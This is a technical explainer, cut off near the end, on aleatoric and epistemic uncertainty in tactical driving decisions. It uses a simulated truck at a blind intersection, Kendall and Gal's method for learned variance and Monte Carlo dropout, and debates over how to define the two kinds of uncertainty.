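# Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Tactical Driving Decisions

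## The two kinds of uncertainty and the driving decisions they affect

A prediction can turn out wrong because of aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for dice) would remain even with more training data of the same kind. Epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge) comes from gaps in what a model has learned, and more or better training data could reduce it. The distinction matters in automated driving because a learned driving system encounters both, sometimes at the same junction, and should react to them differently.

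### A truck at a blind crossing

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) simulated such a junction in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*. A 12 m truck starts 200 m south of a crossing and aims for 15 m/s (54 km/h). It must yield to cars from the east and west, but obstacles near the corners hide most of the side road until the truck is close. Once a second, the software picks one of three actions: "stop" brakes to stop at the line, "cruise" holds the current speed, and "go" moves toward the target speed. The truck is the ego vehicle, the field's name for the vehicle the system drives.

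Cars enter at random, on average one every ten seconds in the light-traffic version and one every two seconds in the dense one. Each car has a preferred speed between 10 and 15 m/s and either goes straight or turns right. The cars also ignore the truck, which is unrealistic. The simulator's cars would normally brake for a truck that cut in front of them, but Hoel and colleagues switched this off so that bad decisions would show up as collisions.

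Now put the truck 60 m from the crossing. There may be a car behind the building or there may not. The software could practise another million approaches and learn exactly how often a car turns up, and it would still know nothing about this particular one. The same goes for a visible car that might turn off before it reaches the truck's path. This is aleatoric uncertainty. (A camera on the far corner would reveal the hidden car, which is one reason people argue about where to draw the line.)

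To test epistemic uncertainty, Hoel and colleagues took the trained software and raised the top speed of the crossing cars in steps from 15 to 25 m/s. They also started the truck just short of the junction, past the obstacles, at 7 m/s, so that blocked views would not affect the results. In one of these runs, a car approaches in plain sight at 23 m/s. No car in training went faster than 15 m/s, so the software was never trained on gaps that close this quickly. A car 100 m away arrives in 6.7 seconds at 15 m/s and in 4.3 seconds at 23 m/s. Training with faster cars would remove this uncertainty, but no amount of training would remove the uncertainty about a car hidden behind an obstacle.

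Aleatoric uncertainty can be homoscedastic, meaning the same for every input, or heteroscedastic, meaning it depends on the input. A distance sensor has homoscedastic noise if its typical error is about 10 cm whatever it measures. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) illustrates the heteroscedastic kind with a network that judges distance from a single photograph. The network should be confident about a scene with rich texture and strong perspective lines, and very unsure about a blank wall. Uncertainty at the crossing is also heteroscedastic. The outcome of "go" is much less certain while the buildings block the view than once the truck can see down the side road, so a single constant for how random traffic is would not help the truck.

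### Which decisions are at stake

"Stop", "cruise" and "go" are tactical decisions, meaning choices of maneuver over the next few seconds. Hoel's doctoral thesis, *Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving using Reinforcement Learning* (2021), describes the usual three levels of decision-making. The strategic level picks the route. The tactical level adapts the plan to the traffic, for instance by changing lane or by deciding whether to stop at an intersection or drive through. The operational level computes the detailed path and speeds that carry out the chosen maneuver, which is also known as motion planning, and controls the steering, throttle and brakes.

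The truck's route is "straight on", and a standard car-following formula handles the low-level control by converting each action into an acceleration between −3 and 1 m/s². The truck can therefore brake only gently. From 15 m/s it needs 37.5 m to stop, so if it chooses "stop" any closer to the line, it cannot stop before the crossing. Tactical decisions therefore depend on the low-level braking limit. Some planners do not separate the two levels and search directly for a trajectory.

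Uncertainty matters most at the tactical level. The route rarely depends on what one driver is about to do, and Hoel regards low-level control as a mature field that classical methods can handle. But whether a truck should enter a crossing depends on cars hidden from its sensors and on other drivers' intentions, which it cannot observe. Engineers once wrote rules for such decisions by hand. The Carnegie Mellon team won the DARPA Urban Challenge, a robot-car contest, with separate rule-based modules for each type of driving situation. Hoel doubts that this approach scales to real roads, because nobody can list every situation in advance, and therefore uses software that learns. The drawback is that this software is a black box, which outputs a decision without any indication of how far to trust it.

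### Rewards, returns and Q-values

The truck's software learns by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the learner, or agent, observes a state, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. At the crossing, the state is a list of positions, speeds and headings for the truck and every car it can see within 200 m. The reward is +10 for getting across and −10 for a collision or for coming within 2.5 m of another vehicle lengthwise or 1 m sideways. In all other seconds the reward is 0.

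Rewards arrive late, so the agent needs a way to credit an action now for something that happens ten seconds on. The return does this. It is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Hoel and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.95 per one-second step. The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking it in a given state and following the agent's usual policy afterwards, $Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a]$. The simplest agent estimates a Q-value for each action and takes the action with the highest one.

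Suppose, with invented numbers, that "go" gets the truck across in five seconds, for a return of 10 × 0.95⁵, or about 7.7, while waiting for a clear gap takes twenty seconds and returns about 3.6. Now suppose "go" has a one in ten chance of ending in a crash, also after five seconds, for a return of about −7.7. Its Q-value is then 0.9 × 7.7 − 0.1 × 7.7, or roughly 6.2, which is still higher than the value of waiting. Waiting has the higher value only if the chance of a crash exceeds about 27%. An agent that chooses by average return alone will therefore take that risk, and in light traffic the agents that Hoel and colleagues trained this way crashed in about one test run in ten.

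A bigger penalty for crashes would lower the average return of "go", but Hoel and colleagues object that rewards of very different sizes cause numerical problems in training, and that the parts of a more complicated reward are hard to tune against each other. Whatever the penalty, the average hides that "go" has two very different outcomes, here +7.7 and −7.7. That spread of returns is the aleatoric uncertainty of the decision.

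### How a model's ignorance becomes visible

The agent can observe aleatoric uncertainty during training as spread in the outcomes. Epistemic uncertainty is harder to detect because a network outputs a value for any input, familiar or not. The standard method is to compare the predictions of different models that fit the data equally well.

Suppose we fit a very small model, a straight line that predicts a car's stopping distance from its speed, to noisy measurements between 10 and 15 m/s. Two lines fit about equally well. They cross at 12.5 m/s, and one rises by 4 m for each extra m/s while the other rises by 5 m. Their predictions differ by 2.5 m at 15 m/s and by 10.5 m at 23 m/s. The data don't show which line is better, and the gap between their predictions grows with distance from the data.

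A neural network is the same kind of model with far more adjustable numbers, called weights. Ordinary training settles on one value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network instead keeps a probability distribution over the weights, so every setting that explains the training data reasonably well contributes to the output. Computing this exactly is infeasible for a large network. A common substitute is an ensemble of several networks trained for the same task, whose disagreement is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. If ten networks all put the Q-value of "go" near 6.2, they agree on the average outcome, though the action may still be risky. If their estimates range from −4 to 9, the mean is not a sound basis for a decision.

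The usual measure of spread for a forecast over categories, such as "this car will go straight" and "this car will turn", is entropy, $H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$. With logarithms to base 2, a 50/50 forecast has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 95/5 forecast about 0.29 bits. But entropy alone does not show why a forecast is spread out. Ten networks might each forecast 50/50 because half the cars at this junction turn. Or five networks might give a turn a probability near 1 and the other five a probability near 0, which also averages to 50/50. The averaged forecast has an entropy of 1 bit in both cases, but more training would help only in the second.

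### Where the distinction came from

Engineers used the terms aleatoric and epistemic before deep learning researchers did. When Kendall and Gal introduce them, they cite "Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?", a 2009 paper by Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen in the journal *Structural Safety*. Neural network researchers were already working with distributions over weights in the early 1990s, and in 1994 David Nix and Andreas Weigend trained a model to estimate the noise in its targets along with the answer. Yarin Gal's 2016 Cambridge thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, set out a practical Bayesian treatment for modern networks.

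A year later, Kendall and Gal combined both kinds of uncertainty in one vision model, whereas earlier work in Bayesian deep learning had captured one or the other. They tested it on labelling each pixel by object type and estimating each pixel's distance, two tasks that also arise with a car's cameras.

Kendall and Gal (2017) concluded that modeling aleatoric uncertainty is most useful with large datasets, because the data have already explained away most of the epistemic uncertainty. They also concluded that safety-critical systems need to model epistemic uncertainty, because only it identifies inputs unlike anything in training. Both conclusions can be true, because a large dataset covers the ordinary cases that dominate average scores, while accidents tend to happen in the others. The first conclusion deserves some caution, though, because one of the datasets behind it, a set of road scenes,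 has only 367 training images.

### The crash that opens the 2017 paper

Kendall and Gal motivate their work with a crash in May 2016, which they describe as the first fatality caused by an assisted driving system. The perception system had confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky. They write that if the system had estimated its uncertainty, it might have made a better decision and "likely" avoided the disaster. In their conclusion, they state more firmly that real-time Bayesian deep learning could have averted it.

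The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) describes a crash near Williston, Florida. A Tesla Model S was traveling at 74 mph on Autopilot, Tesla's package of adaptive cruise control and automatic lane-keeping, when an oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car went under the semitrailer without braking, and its driver died. The board gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design allowed him to disengage from driving for long periods. In 37 minutes on Autopilot, the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds.

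The NTSB found that the car "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck" crossing its path, which is a different failure from mistaking a trailer for sky. No one can check what the camera recorded of the scene, because the images that investigators recovered from the car were unrelated to the crash. A witness said that sun glare was not a problem, and the sun was high and behind the car. This does not quite refute the sky explanation, since a white trailer can blend into a pale sky without glare.

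The story seems to go back to Tesla. Electrek's *A fatal Tesla Autopilot accident prompts an evaluation by NHTSA* reprints the company's statement, which attributes the crash to low contrast between a white trailer and a bright sky. It says that neither the driver nor Autopilot "noticed" the trailer, which is a weaker claim than "confused". Kendall and Gal, however, cite a report by the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). That report, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), does not mention the sky. It explains that the camera's chip classified targets using a large dataset of vehicles seen from behind. A footnote adds that the side of a trailer would not count as a "true" target in that dataset, and that the radar was meant to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car.

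White against white is a poor signal, so it is mostly a case of aleatoric uncertainty. A trailer seen from the side by a system built around the backs of vehicles is a gap in coverage, which is much closer to epistemic uncertainty. The crash therefore arguably supports Kendall and Gal's case for epistemic uncertainty better in the regulator's version than in their own. The crash doesn't show that an uncertainty estimate would have saved the driver. NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers and found none whose automatic brakes, up to model year 2016, were meant to react to crossing traffic, so something other than the automatic brakes would have had to act on a warning from the vision system. Real-time epistemic estimates were also not yet available for large networks, a problem Kendall and Gal leave to future research.

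The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a crash on 1 March 2019 in Delray Beach, Florida, in which a partially automated Tesla struck a semitrailer just behind its midpoint, ran underneath and lost its roof. Tesla had called the circumstances of an earlier, similar crash extremely rare.

### Caution or distrust

Drivers, whether human or automated, should respond to aleatoric uncertainty with caution. When a building blocks a truck's view down a side road, the truck can still rely on what it has learned, including how often cars come out from behind the building. It should use that knowledge to slow down or wait, which makes the trip longer but a crash less likely. It can also creep forward to get a better view.

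High epistemic uncertainty is a reason to stop relying on the model's estimates. For the car at 23 m/s, the estimate of the risk is as untested as the estimate of the benefit, so choosing the "safest" action by those estimates offers little protection. The system needs a response that does not depend on them. Hoel and colleagues use a fallback maneuver, a fixed cautious action that takes over when the system is too uncertain, which in their case is to stop before the intersection. If the truck can no longer brake in time to stop short of the line, the agent chooses the action instead, because a truck that halts in the middle of a crossing may cause the collision that stopping was meant to prevent.

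## Deciding which uncertainty counts as reducible

Caution and distrust are different responses, so the designer has to decide which uncertainties at the crossing call for which. This decision comes before any measurement, because the separate estimates of chance and ignorance depend on what the designer counts as chance.

Uncertainty usually counts as reducible if more data would lower it, but a designer can change more than the amount of data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are meaningful only relative to a setting with four parts: the model's inputs, the outcomes it predicts, the family of models considered, and the probability distribution that generates the data.

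For the truck, the inputs are the position, speed and heading of each visible vehicle, and the outcome is the return. The models are all the possible weights of one network design, and the distribution is the simulator's traffic. If the designer keeps all four fixed, epistemic uncertainty is whatever more samples would remove. Changing any of them can make some epistemic uncertainty aleatoric, or the reverse.

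### The hidden car

Suppose, using an invented number, that a car behind the building is about to cross the truck's path in one approach out of ten. The software's estimate of that rate is typically off by about 3 percentage points after 100 practice approaches, and by about 0.03 points after a million. This error is epistemic, and practice has nearly eliminated it. The one-in-ten chance itself, which Hoel and colleagues call aleatoric, remains, and its entropy is 0.47 bits.

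If the truck creeps forward until the building no longer blocks the view, the software detects either a car or an empty road, and the 0.47 bits drop to roughly zero. This happens because the truck has moved to a different input value, one for which the outcome is nearly certain. Nobody collected training data, added an input variable or changed the network. Strictly speaking, the uncertainty at 60 m has not changed.

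*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) reviews contradictory definitions of the two terms, and one of its cases is very close to this one. A chatbot is unsure what a user means but can ask a follow-up question. The uncertainty is irreducible if we consider only the conversation so far, but reducible if we also count the questions the chatbot could still ask. Kirchhof and colleagues see equally good arguments for both readings.

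At the crossing, it helps to separate uncertainty that the truck can reduce by looking from uncertainty that more training data can reduce. Looking resolves the uncertainty about the hidden car, which more training would not. The truck already has a clear view of the car at 23 m/s, so the remaining uncertainty comes from a gap in the network's training, which more data can reduce.

The software that Hoel and colleagues trained does take looking into account, but indirectly, because returns also depend on the truck's later choices. They trained one version to give more weight to bad outcomes, and it learned to pass the blocked corner slowly enough to stop if a car appeared. As this version approaches the corner, its returns for "go" and "cruise" vary widely, because after either action the truck could no longer brake in time. The aleatoric uncertainty they measure is therefore the uncertainty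 that remains after all the looking the truck's policy allows, so it depends on the policy.

### Another driver's intention

Hoel and colleagues name other drivers' intentions as the second source of chance, and the software's inputs don't include turn signals. In one test run, a car from the west had slowed down behind another car that was turning. The software treated the low speed as a sign that this car would turn too, and it favored "go" with a small estimated probability of collision, but "go" would have ended in a crash.

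If half the cars at a junction turn, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a given car will turn. Suppose 90% of turning drivers signal and 2% of the others leave their signal on by mistake. Adding the turn signal as an input then lowers the average uncertainty to 0.31 bits, even though the junction and the drivers are the same. According to *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating estimates of both kinds of uncertainty, more samples cannot reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but measuring additional features can, by reformulating the problem.

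Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that adding inputs tends to raise epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit and needs more data. Among 1,000 recorded cars, for example, only about ten would have signaled and then gone straight, so the network would have few examples of the combination that is most dangerous for a truck pulling out.

Seeing turn signals also reduces uncertainty only on average. At a junction where one car in twenty turns, a car is fairly predictable (0.29 bits) until its signal comes on. With the same error rates as before, a signaling car has about a 70% chance of turning, which is 0.88 bits, so the truck's uncertainty about that car correctly rises.

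### A label the modeler chooses

Structural engineers dealt with this problem before the two terms reached deep learning. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory (their spelling) if the modeler does not. The label therefore depends on the modeler's plans. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote them as saying that the concepts are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis".

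Whether the uncertainty about a turning driver's intention is reducible depends on the designer. It is aleatory for a designer who has no way of reading turn signals and epistemic for one who is about to add that ability. For the hidden car, the classification also depends on time. In Kirchhof and colleagues' retelling of the 2009 argument, an uncertainty is epistemic until the modeler stops asking questions, and then it becomes aleatory. For the truck, the braking distance determines when that happens. If the view opens up 20 m before the line, a truck traveling below about 11 m/s can still stop after the hidden area becomes visible. A truck traveling at 15 m/s needs 37.5 m, so by the time the car is visible, the truck can no longer stop before the line.

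The speeding car is a harder case. Suppose the project has run out of money and nobody plans to train on faster traffic. Taken literally, the 2009 rule would classify the network's uncertainty about a car at 23 m/s as aleatory, since the modeler doesn't foresee reducing it. But the network's probabilities for that car are as unfounded as before the budget ran out, and it would be a mistake to treat them as sound odds. The modeler's choice of label doesn't change whether the estimate has any data behind it.

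Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argue that the choice should be made carefully, most importantly because epistemic uncertainty can make separate events depend on each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that truck software A has a known average rate of one crash in 1,000 crossings. Software B has a 90% chance of being flawless and a 10% chance of having a defect that causes an average of one crash in 100 crossings. The risk on a single crossing is 0.1% for both, and both have an expected total of one crash over 1,000 crossings. But the chance of five or more crashes is about 0.4% with A and about 10% with B, because the same possible defect affects every crossing B makes. An operator who treated B's uncertainty as independent chance at each crossing would underestimate the probability of five or more crashes by a factor of more than twenty.

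### Where the definitions collide

A designer who has settled what may change still has to pick a formula, and the formulas in use don't agree.

Kirchhof and colleagues give a minimal example in which a learner estimates a single probability, such as the chance that a certain kind of car turns. After training, only the values 0 and 1 still fit the data, so either these cars always turn or they never do. The question is how large the epistemic uncertainty is in this case.

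A common definition equates it with disagreement, computed as the entropy of the averaged forecast minus the average entropy of the separate forecasts. The averaged forecast has an entropy of 1 bit and each separate forecast has none, so the result is 1 bit, the maximum. Another definition, which follows from axioms that Wimmer and colleagues proposed, goes by how many models are still in the running. The learner started with every number between 0 and 1 and is down to two, so its epistemic uncertainty is close to zero. It would be at its maximum if every value between 0 and 1 were still equally plausible, a state in which the disagreement formula gives only 0.28 bits. The two definitions put the same two states in opposite order. (A third approach measures how far an input lies from the training data, and gives no answer here until somebody supplies that distance.)

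If the truck must decide now whether to pull out in front of such a car, disagreement is the more useful number, because the two remaining models imply opposite decisions. The count is more useful for judging how much work it would take to resolve the uncertainty. Watching a single car would show which model is right, whereas estimating an unknown rate to within a few percentage points takes hundreds of cars.

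Researchers also disagree about how to classify error from a model family that is too simple. The straight line that predicted stopping distance from speed has this kind of error, because real stopping distance grows with the square of speed ($v^2/6$ for a vehicle that brakes at 3 m/s²). Even when fitted to unlimited measurements between 10 and 15 m/s, the line is off by up to 0.7 m within that range. Some researchers define aleatoric uncertainty as the error that remains for the best model in the chosen family, so they count the 0.7 m as aleatoric. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count it as epistemic, because a designer could switch to a curve.

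The dispute matters in practice when the line is used at 23 m/s, where it predicts about 70 m and the true distance is 88 m. Ten lines fitted to unlimited data would be identical, so an ensemble of them would show no disagreement despite being 18 m wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman expect this problem to largely disappear for neural networks, which can fit almost any curve. They add that this depends on the other assumptions holding, including that the future resembles the training data.

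*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the standard disagreement formula for epistemic uncertainty contradicts the standard definition, "what more training data removes". In its example, a fair coin toss sets a hidden switch. At place A, outcomes are coin flips regardless of the switch, and at place B, the outcome is the switch's position. All the training data come from A, but the question is about B. The learner has 1 bit of uncertainty, and the formula classes all of it as epistemic because anyone who knew the switch's position would have none. More data from A would never reduce this uncertainty, but a single observation at B would remove it.

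Young proposes three categories in place of two: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source would reduce. The speeding car belongs mostly in the third category. Young also shows that if the usual data contain a few examples from the other source, the number of samples needed grows as those examples get rarer. If one recorded car in 10,000 is speeding, the designer needs something like 10,000 recorded cars before the speeding examples help at all. The proof uses an extreme case, in which data from one source carry no information about the other. Cars at 15 and 23 m/s obey the same physics, so a network should be able to learn something about speeding cars from ordinary traffic, though this isn't guaranteed.

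### Starting from the decision

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, think the two words are trying to carry too many ideas, and they rebuild the subject from decision theory. Their starting point is the decision that somebody has to make and a loss $\ell(a,z)$, which is the cost of taking action $a$ when the unknown fact turns out to be $z$. The model supplies probabilities for $z$. The best action is the one with the lowest expected loss under those probabilities, and the uncertainty is the loss that one still expects after choosing it:

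$$h = \min_a \mathbb{E}[\ell(a,z)]$$

Familiar measures come out as special cases. Suppose the action is to guess a number, such as the seconds until a car arrives, and the loss is the squared error. For any guess $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}[(a-z)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(z) + (a-\mathbb{E}[z])^2.$$

The best guess is the mean, which makes the last term zero, so the uncertainty is the variance. If the car is equally likely to arrive in 4 or 8 seconds, the best guess is 6 and the uncertainty is 4 (in squared seconds).

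Now suppose the action is to announce a whole forecast $q$, and the loss is $-\log q(z)$, which punishes a forecaster for giving a low probability to what then happens. If the model's own probabilities are $p$, the expected loss is

$$-\sum_z p(z)\log q(z) = H(p) + \sum_z p(z)\log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}.$$

The last sum is never negative and is zero only when $q=p$, so the best forecast is $p$ itself, which leaves only the entropy $H(p)$. Variance and entropy therefore measure uncertainty for different decisions, and a designer who has specified the decision doesn't need to argue about which is the true measure.

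Unlike in the previous two cases, the truck must choose between going and stopping. Suppose a collision has a loss of 990 and a needless stop has a loss of 10. These numbers are also invented, and they greatly understate how bad a collision is. Stopping when a car is there adds no loss, since the truck had to yield anyway. If the chance of a car is $p$, then "go" has an expected loss of $990p$ and "stop" has one of $10(1-p)$. The uncertainty is the smaller of these two expected losses.

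The uncertainty peaks at 9.9 when $p=1\%$, where the decision switches from "go" to "stop". At $p=50\%$ it is 5, because stopping is clearly right and is needless only half the time. Entropy is instead highest at 50% and is 0.08 bits at 1%. A truck that used entropy as its alarm would therefore register little uncertainty where the choice between going and stopping is closest.

Bickford Smith and colleagues define the reducible part of uncertainty as the current uncertainty minus the uncertainty expected after unlimited new data. The remainder is irreducible. The split depends on which data are collected, so the designer has to specify how they will be gathered. Bickford Smith and colleagues have training data in mind, but the same subtraction works for observations made while driving, such as a look around a corner.

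At a familiar junction, the software puts the chance of a hidden car at 10%, and that figure is well established. At an unfamiliar one, it gives equal weight to two possibilities: either the side road is closed and there is never a hidden car, or there is one 20% of the time. The overall chance of a hidden car is 10% at both junctions.

| Junction | Uncertainty now | After endless practice there | After a clear look |
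|---|---|---|---|
| Known 10% | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Either 0% or 20% | 9 | 4 | 0 |

The 4 is an average. If more training shows that the road is closed, the uncertainty falls to 0, and if it shows 20%, the uncertainty is 8. More training would therefore remove nothing at the familiar junction and 5 of the 9 at the other. Looking would remove all the uncertainty at both, and is worth doing if it costs less than 9. There is no need to decide whether the hidden car is "really" aleatoric, because each column is defined by what the designer is allowed to do.

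A single observation can also increase the uncertainty. If the chance of a car is 0.1%, the uncertainty is about 1. If a glow of headlights on a wall raises the chance to 1%, the uncertainty rises to 9.9. Bickford Smith and colleagues allow for this, and the split uses only the average over possible observations.

The framework has its own weaknesses. Someone has to assign a loss to a collision, and the answer depends on that value. Infinite data are never available, so Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest putting less emphasis in practice on the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty, and estimating the effect of a limited batch of new data. This approach also covers several established rules for choosing training examples. The most serious limit for driving is that the probabilities are the model's own. If the network wrongly assigns a 0.01% risk to the car at 23 m/s, the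 formula gives an uncertainty of 0.1, and the truck pulls out. Bickford Smith and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty alone "is not a reliable indicator of whether we can trust a model", and that some check against the outside world is needed.

### Keeping the words and stating the meaning

In a reply quoted in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026), Sale and colleagues (2026) argue that the alleged failures of the old distinction are "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks" and leave the distinction itself intact. They have a point, because the example with two surviving models shows that two formulas conflict, but not that chance and ignorance are the same thing.

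Engineers also still use both terms. Li, in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, gives the example of wind on a building, which is random. Engineers estimate the wind's statistics from limited records, so their description of the randomness is itself uncertain and improves with more data. Following Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, Li advises being very clear about one's assumptions. Kirchhof and colleagues give nearly the same advice. They would keep "aleatoric" and "epistemic" as rough terms, provided that users say exactly what they mean and what problem the estimate is supposed to solve. They also cite evidence that the two estimates often rise and fall together in practice, a problem that clearer definitions cannot fix.

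Clear definitions still leave out whatever the designer never thought of. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) gives the example of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where the engineers' analysis was precise but gave too little weight to the effect of launch-day temperature on the rubber seals. The simulated crossing has only passenger cars that go straight or turn right, so the possibility of a cyclist or a car turning left is counted as neither aleatoric nor epistemic uncertainty.

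For a system like the truck's, a designer should write down:

- the decision, the actions available and the cost of each kind of mistake;
- what the software receives as input at the moment it decides, and what it doesn't (here, turn signals);
- where the training data came from, which road users and speeds they cover, and what further data the team could realistically collect;
- what the vehicle can still do to see more, and the last point at which it can stop;
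- the formula behind each reported uncertainty, and which of the two labels includes errors from too simple a model.

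## Estimating both uncertainties in a perception network

Hoel and colleagues' simulator gives the truck the exact position and speed of every visible car. On a real road, a perception network has to estimate these from camera images, and the size of its errors varies between images. The errors are usually larger for a car 90 m away in rain, which covers a few dozen pixels, than for a car 20 m away in daylight, which fills much of the picture.

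Kendall and Gal's method estimates both kinds of uncertainty in a perception network's answer. The network gets an extra output, the learned variance, which predicts how noisy the answer is for each image and serves as the aleatoric part. The software also runs the network many times with slightly different weights, and the spread of the answers is the epistemic part.

### Learning a variance without uncertainty labels

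Suppose the network estimates a car's distance as $\hat y$ and the true distance is $y$. Assume that the true distances scatter around the estimates in a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with variance $\sigma^2$. The probability density of the true distance is then

$$p(y) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\exp\left(-\frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Training looks for the weights that make the recorded distances as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the negative logarithm of this density:

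$$-\log p(y) = \frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

The last term is a constant and has no effect on training. If the variance were the same for every image, the middle term would be constant too, and only the ordinary squared error would matter. Kendall and Gal instead let the network predict a variance for each pixel. In practice it outputs the logarithm, $s = \log\sigma^2$, and the loss for one pixel becomes

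$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-s}(y-\hat y)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}s.$$

Working with the logarithm means that any number the network outputs is valid, and the formula never divides by zero.

Take an estimate that is 3 m off. The loss depends on the variance that the network predicted along with it:

| Predicted variance (m²) | Error term | Variance term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.60 |
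| 100 | 0.045 | 2.30 | 2.35 |

A variance of 1 is overconfident, so the error term is large. Raising the variance to 100 makes the error term almost zero but increases the variance term. The derivative of the loss with respect to $s$ is $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-s}(y-\hat y)^2$, which is zero when the variance equals the squared error, here 9.

This is why the training images need labels only for distance, not for uncertainty. The network learns the uncertainty from its own errors. It can't predict its error on a particular image (if it could, it would correct the estimate), but it can learn the typical error for images that look alike. Suppose that for small, blurred cars it is off by 1 m half the time and by 5 m the other half. The average squared error is 13 m², and predicting a variance of 13 m² gives the lowest average loss.

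However, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* that the variance output fits all of the remaining error, not only the random part, so all of it is counted as aleatoric. If the network misjudges vans by 4 m because the training set has few of them, the loss for vans is lowest at a variance of 16 m², even though more pictures of vans would remove the error.

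### Discounting bad labels

Some training labels are wrong. At the edge of a car, for example, a laser scanner may measure the wall behind it, so a pixel on a car 40 m away gets a label of 70 m. Under ordinary squared error, a pixel's influence on the network's estimate is proportional to its error. That pixel therefore has as much influence as a hundred pixels that are 0.3 m off, and it moves the estimate away from the true distance.

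With a learned variance $e^{s}$, the pull is the error divided by the variance. Suppose one edge pixel in ten has a label that is 30 m off and the rest are nearly right. The average squared error at edges is then about 90, the network learns a variance near 90 for such pixels, and the pull of the bad label drops from 30 to 0.33. The loss also includes a variance term, which is about 2.25 on every edge pixel, including those with good labels, and this discourages the network from predicting high variance everywhere. Kendall and Gal call this learned loss attenuation and stress that it follows from the probability model rather than being added separately.

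In their experiments they replaced the Gaussian with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The loss then contains the absolute error instead of the squared error. They typically found this better for regression tasks in vision. The absolute error also already limits the damage from outliers, since a 30 m error counts 100 times as much as a 0.3 m error instead of 10,000 times.

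### Noise on the scores of a classifier

Labelling each pixel "car", "road" or "building" leaves no error in meters with which to compare a variance. A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Kendall and Gal put the noise on the logits. For each class $c$ the network outputs a logit $f_c$ and a noise level $\sigma_c$. The software then draws $T$ sets of noisy logits, $x_t = f + \sigma\epsilon_t$ with $\epsilon_t$ from a standard bell curve, and averages the resulting probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the average for the labelled class:

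$$L = -\log\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{softmax}(x_t)_c\right).$$

No exact formula for this average exists, but the draws cost little because they repeat only the last step of the computation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit for "car" exceeds the logit for "building" by 2, which gives "car" a probability of 0.88. Three noisy draws change the gap to 5, 2 and −1, giving probabilities of 0.99, 0.88 and 0.27, which average 0.71. The noise raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.34 if the label is "car" and lowers it from 2.13 to 1.25 if the label is "building". Noise therefore lowers the average loss only where labels often contradict the network, in this case more than about one time in five.

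With two classes, the network could reach the same average probability without noise by shrinking the gap between the class scores. A plain classifier's probabilities already reflect uncertainty, and Kendall and Gal concede that every classification task technically has uncertainty that depends on the input. The noise outputs mostly change how much each pixel influences training.

### Sampling the weights

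Everything up to this point uses a single set of weights. For the epistemic part, Kendall and Gal turn to a Bayesian neural network. Bayes' rule defines its distribution over the weights $W$, given the training images $X$ and labels $Y$:

$$p(W \mid X, Y) = \frac{p(Y \mid X, W)\,p(W)}{p(Y \mid X)}.$$

Here $p(W)$ is the prior, a guess about the weights before seeing any data, and $p(Y \mid X, W)$ measures how well given weights explain the labels. The result is the posterior. The denominator is the numerator integrated over every possible setting of millions of weights, which is infeasible to compute.

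Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on after training. Dropout is a training method that switches off random units at each step so that the network can't rely on any one of them, and engineers normally turn it off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that training with dropout is a form of approximate Bayesian inference, and that leaving it on afterwards amounts to drawing weights from an approximate posterior. Each run uses a different random part of the network, and training forces these parts to agree only where the data settle the answer.

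This crude approximation allows each weight to be either close to its trained value or close to zero, and training finds the distribution of this form closest to the true posterior. The true posterior may look quite different, so the spread of the answers may be too large or too small.

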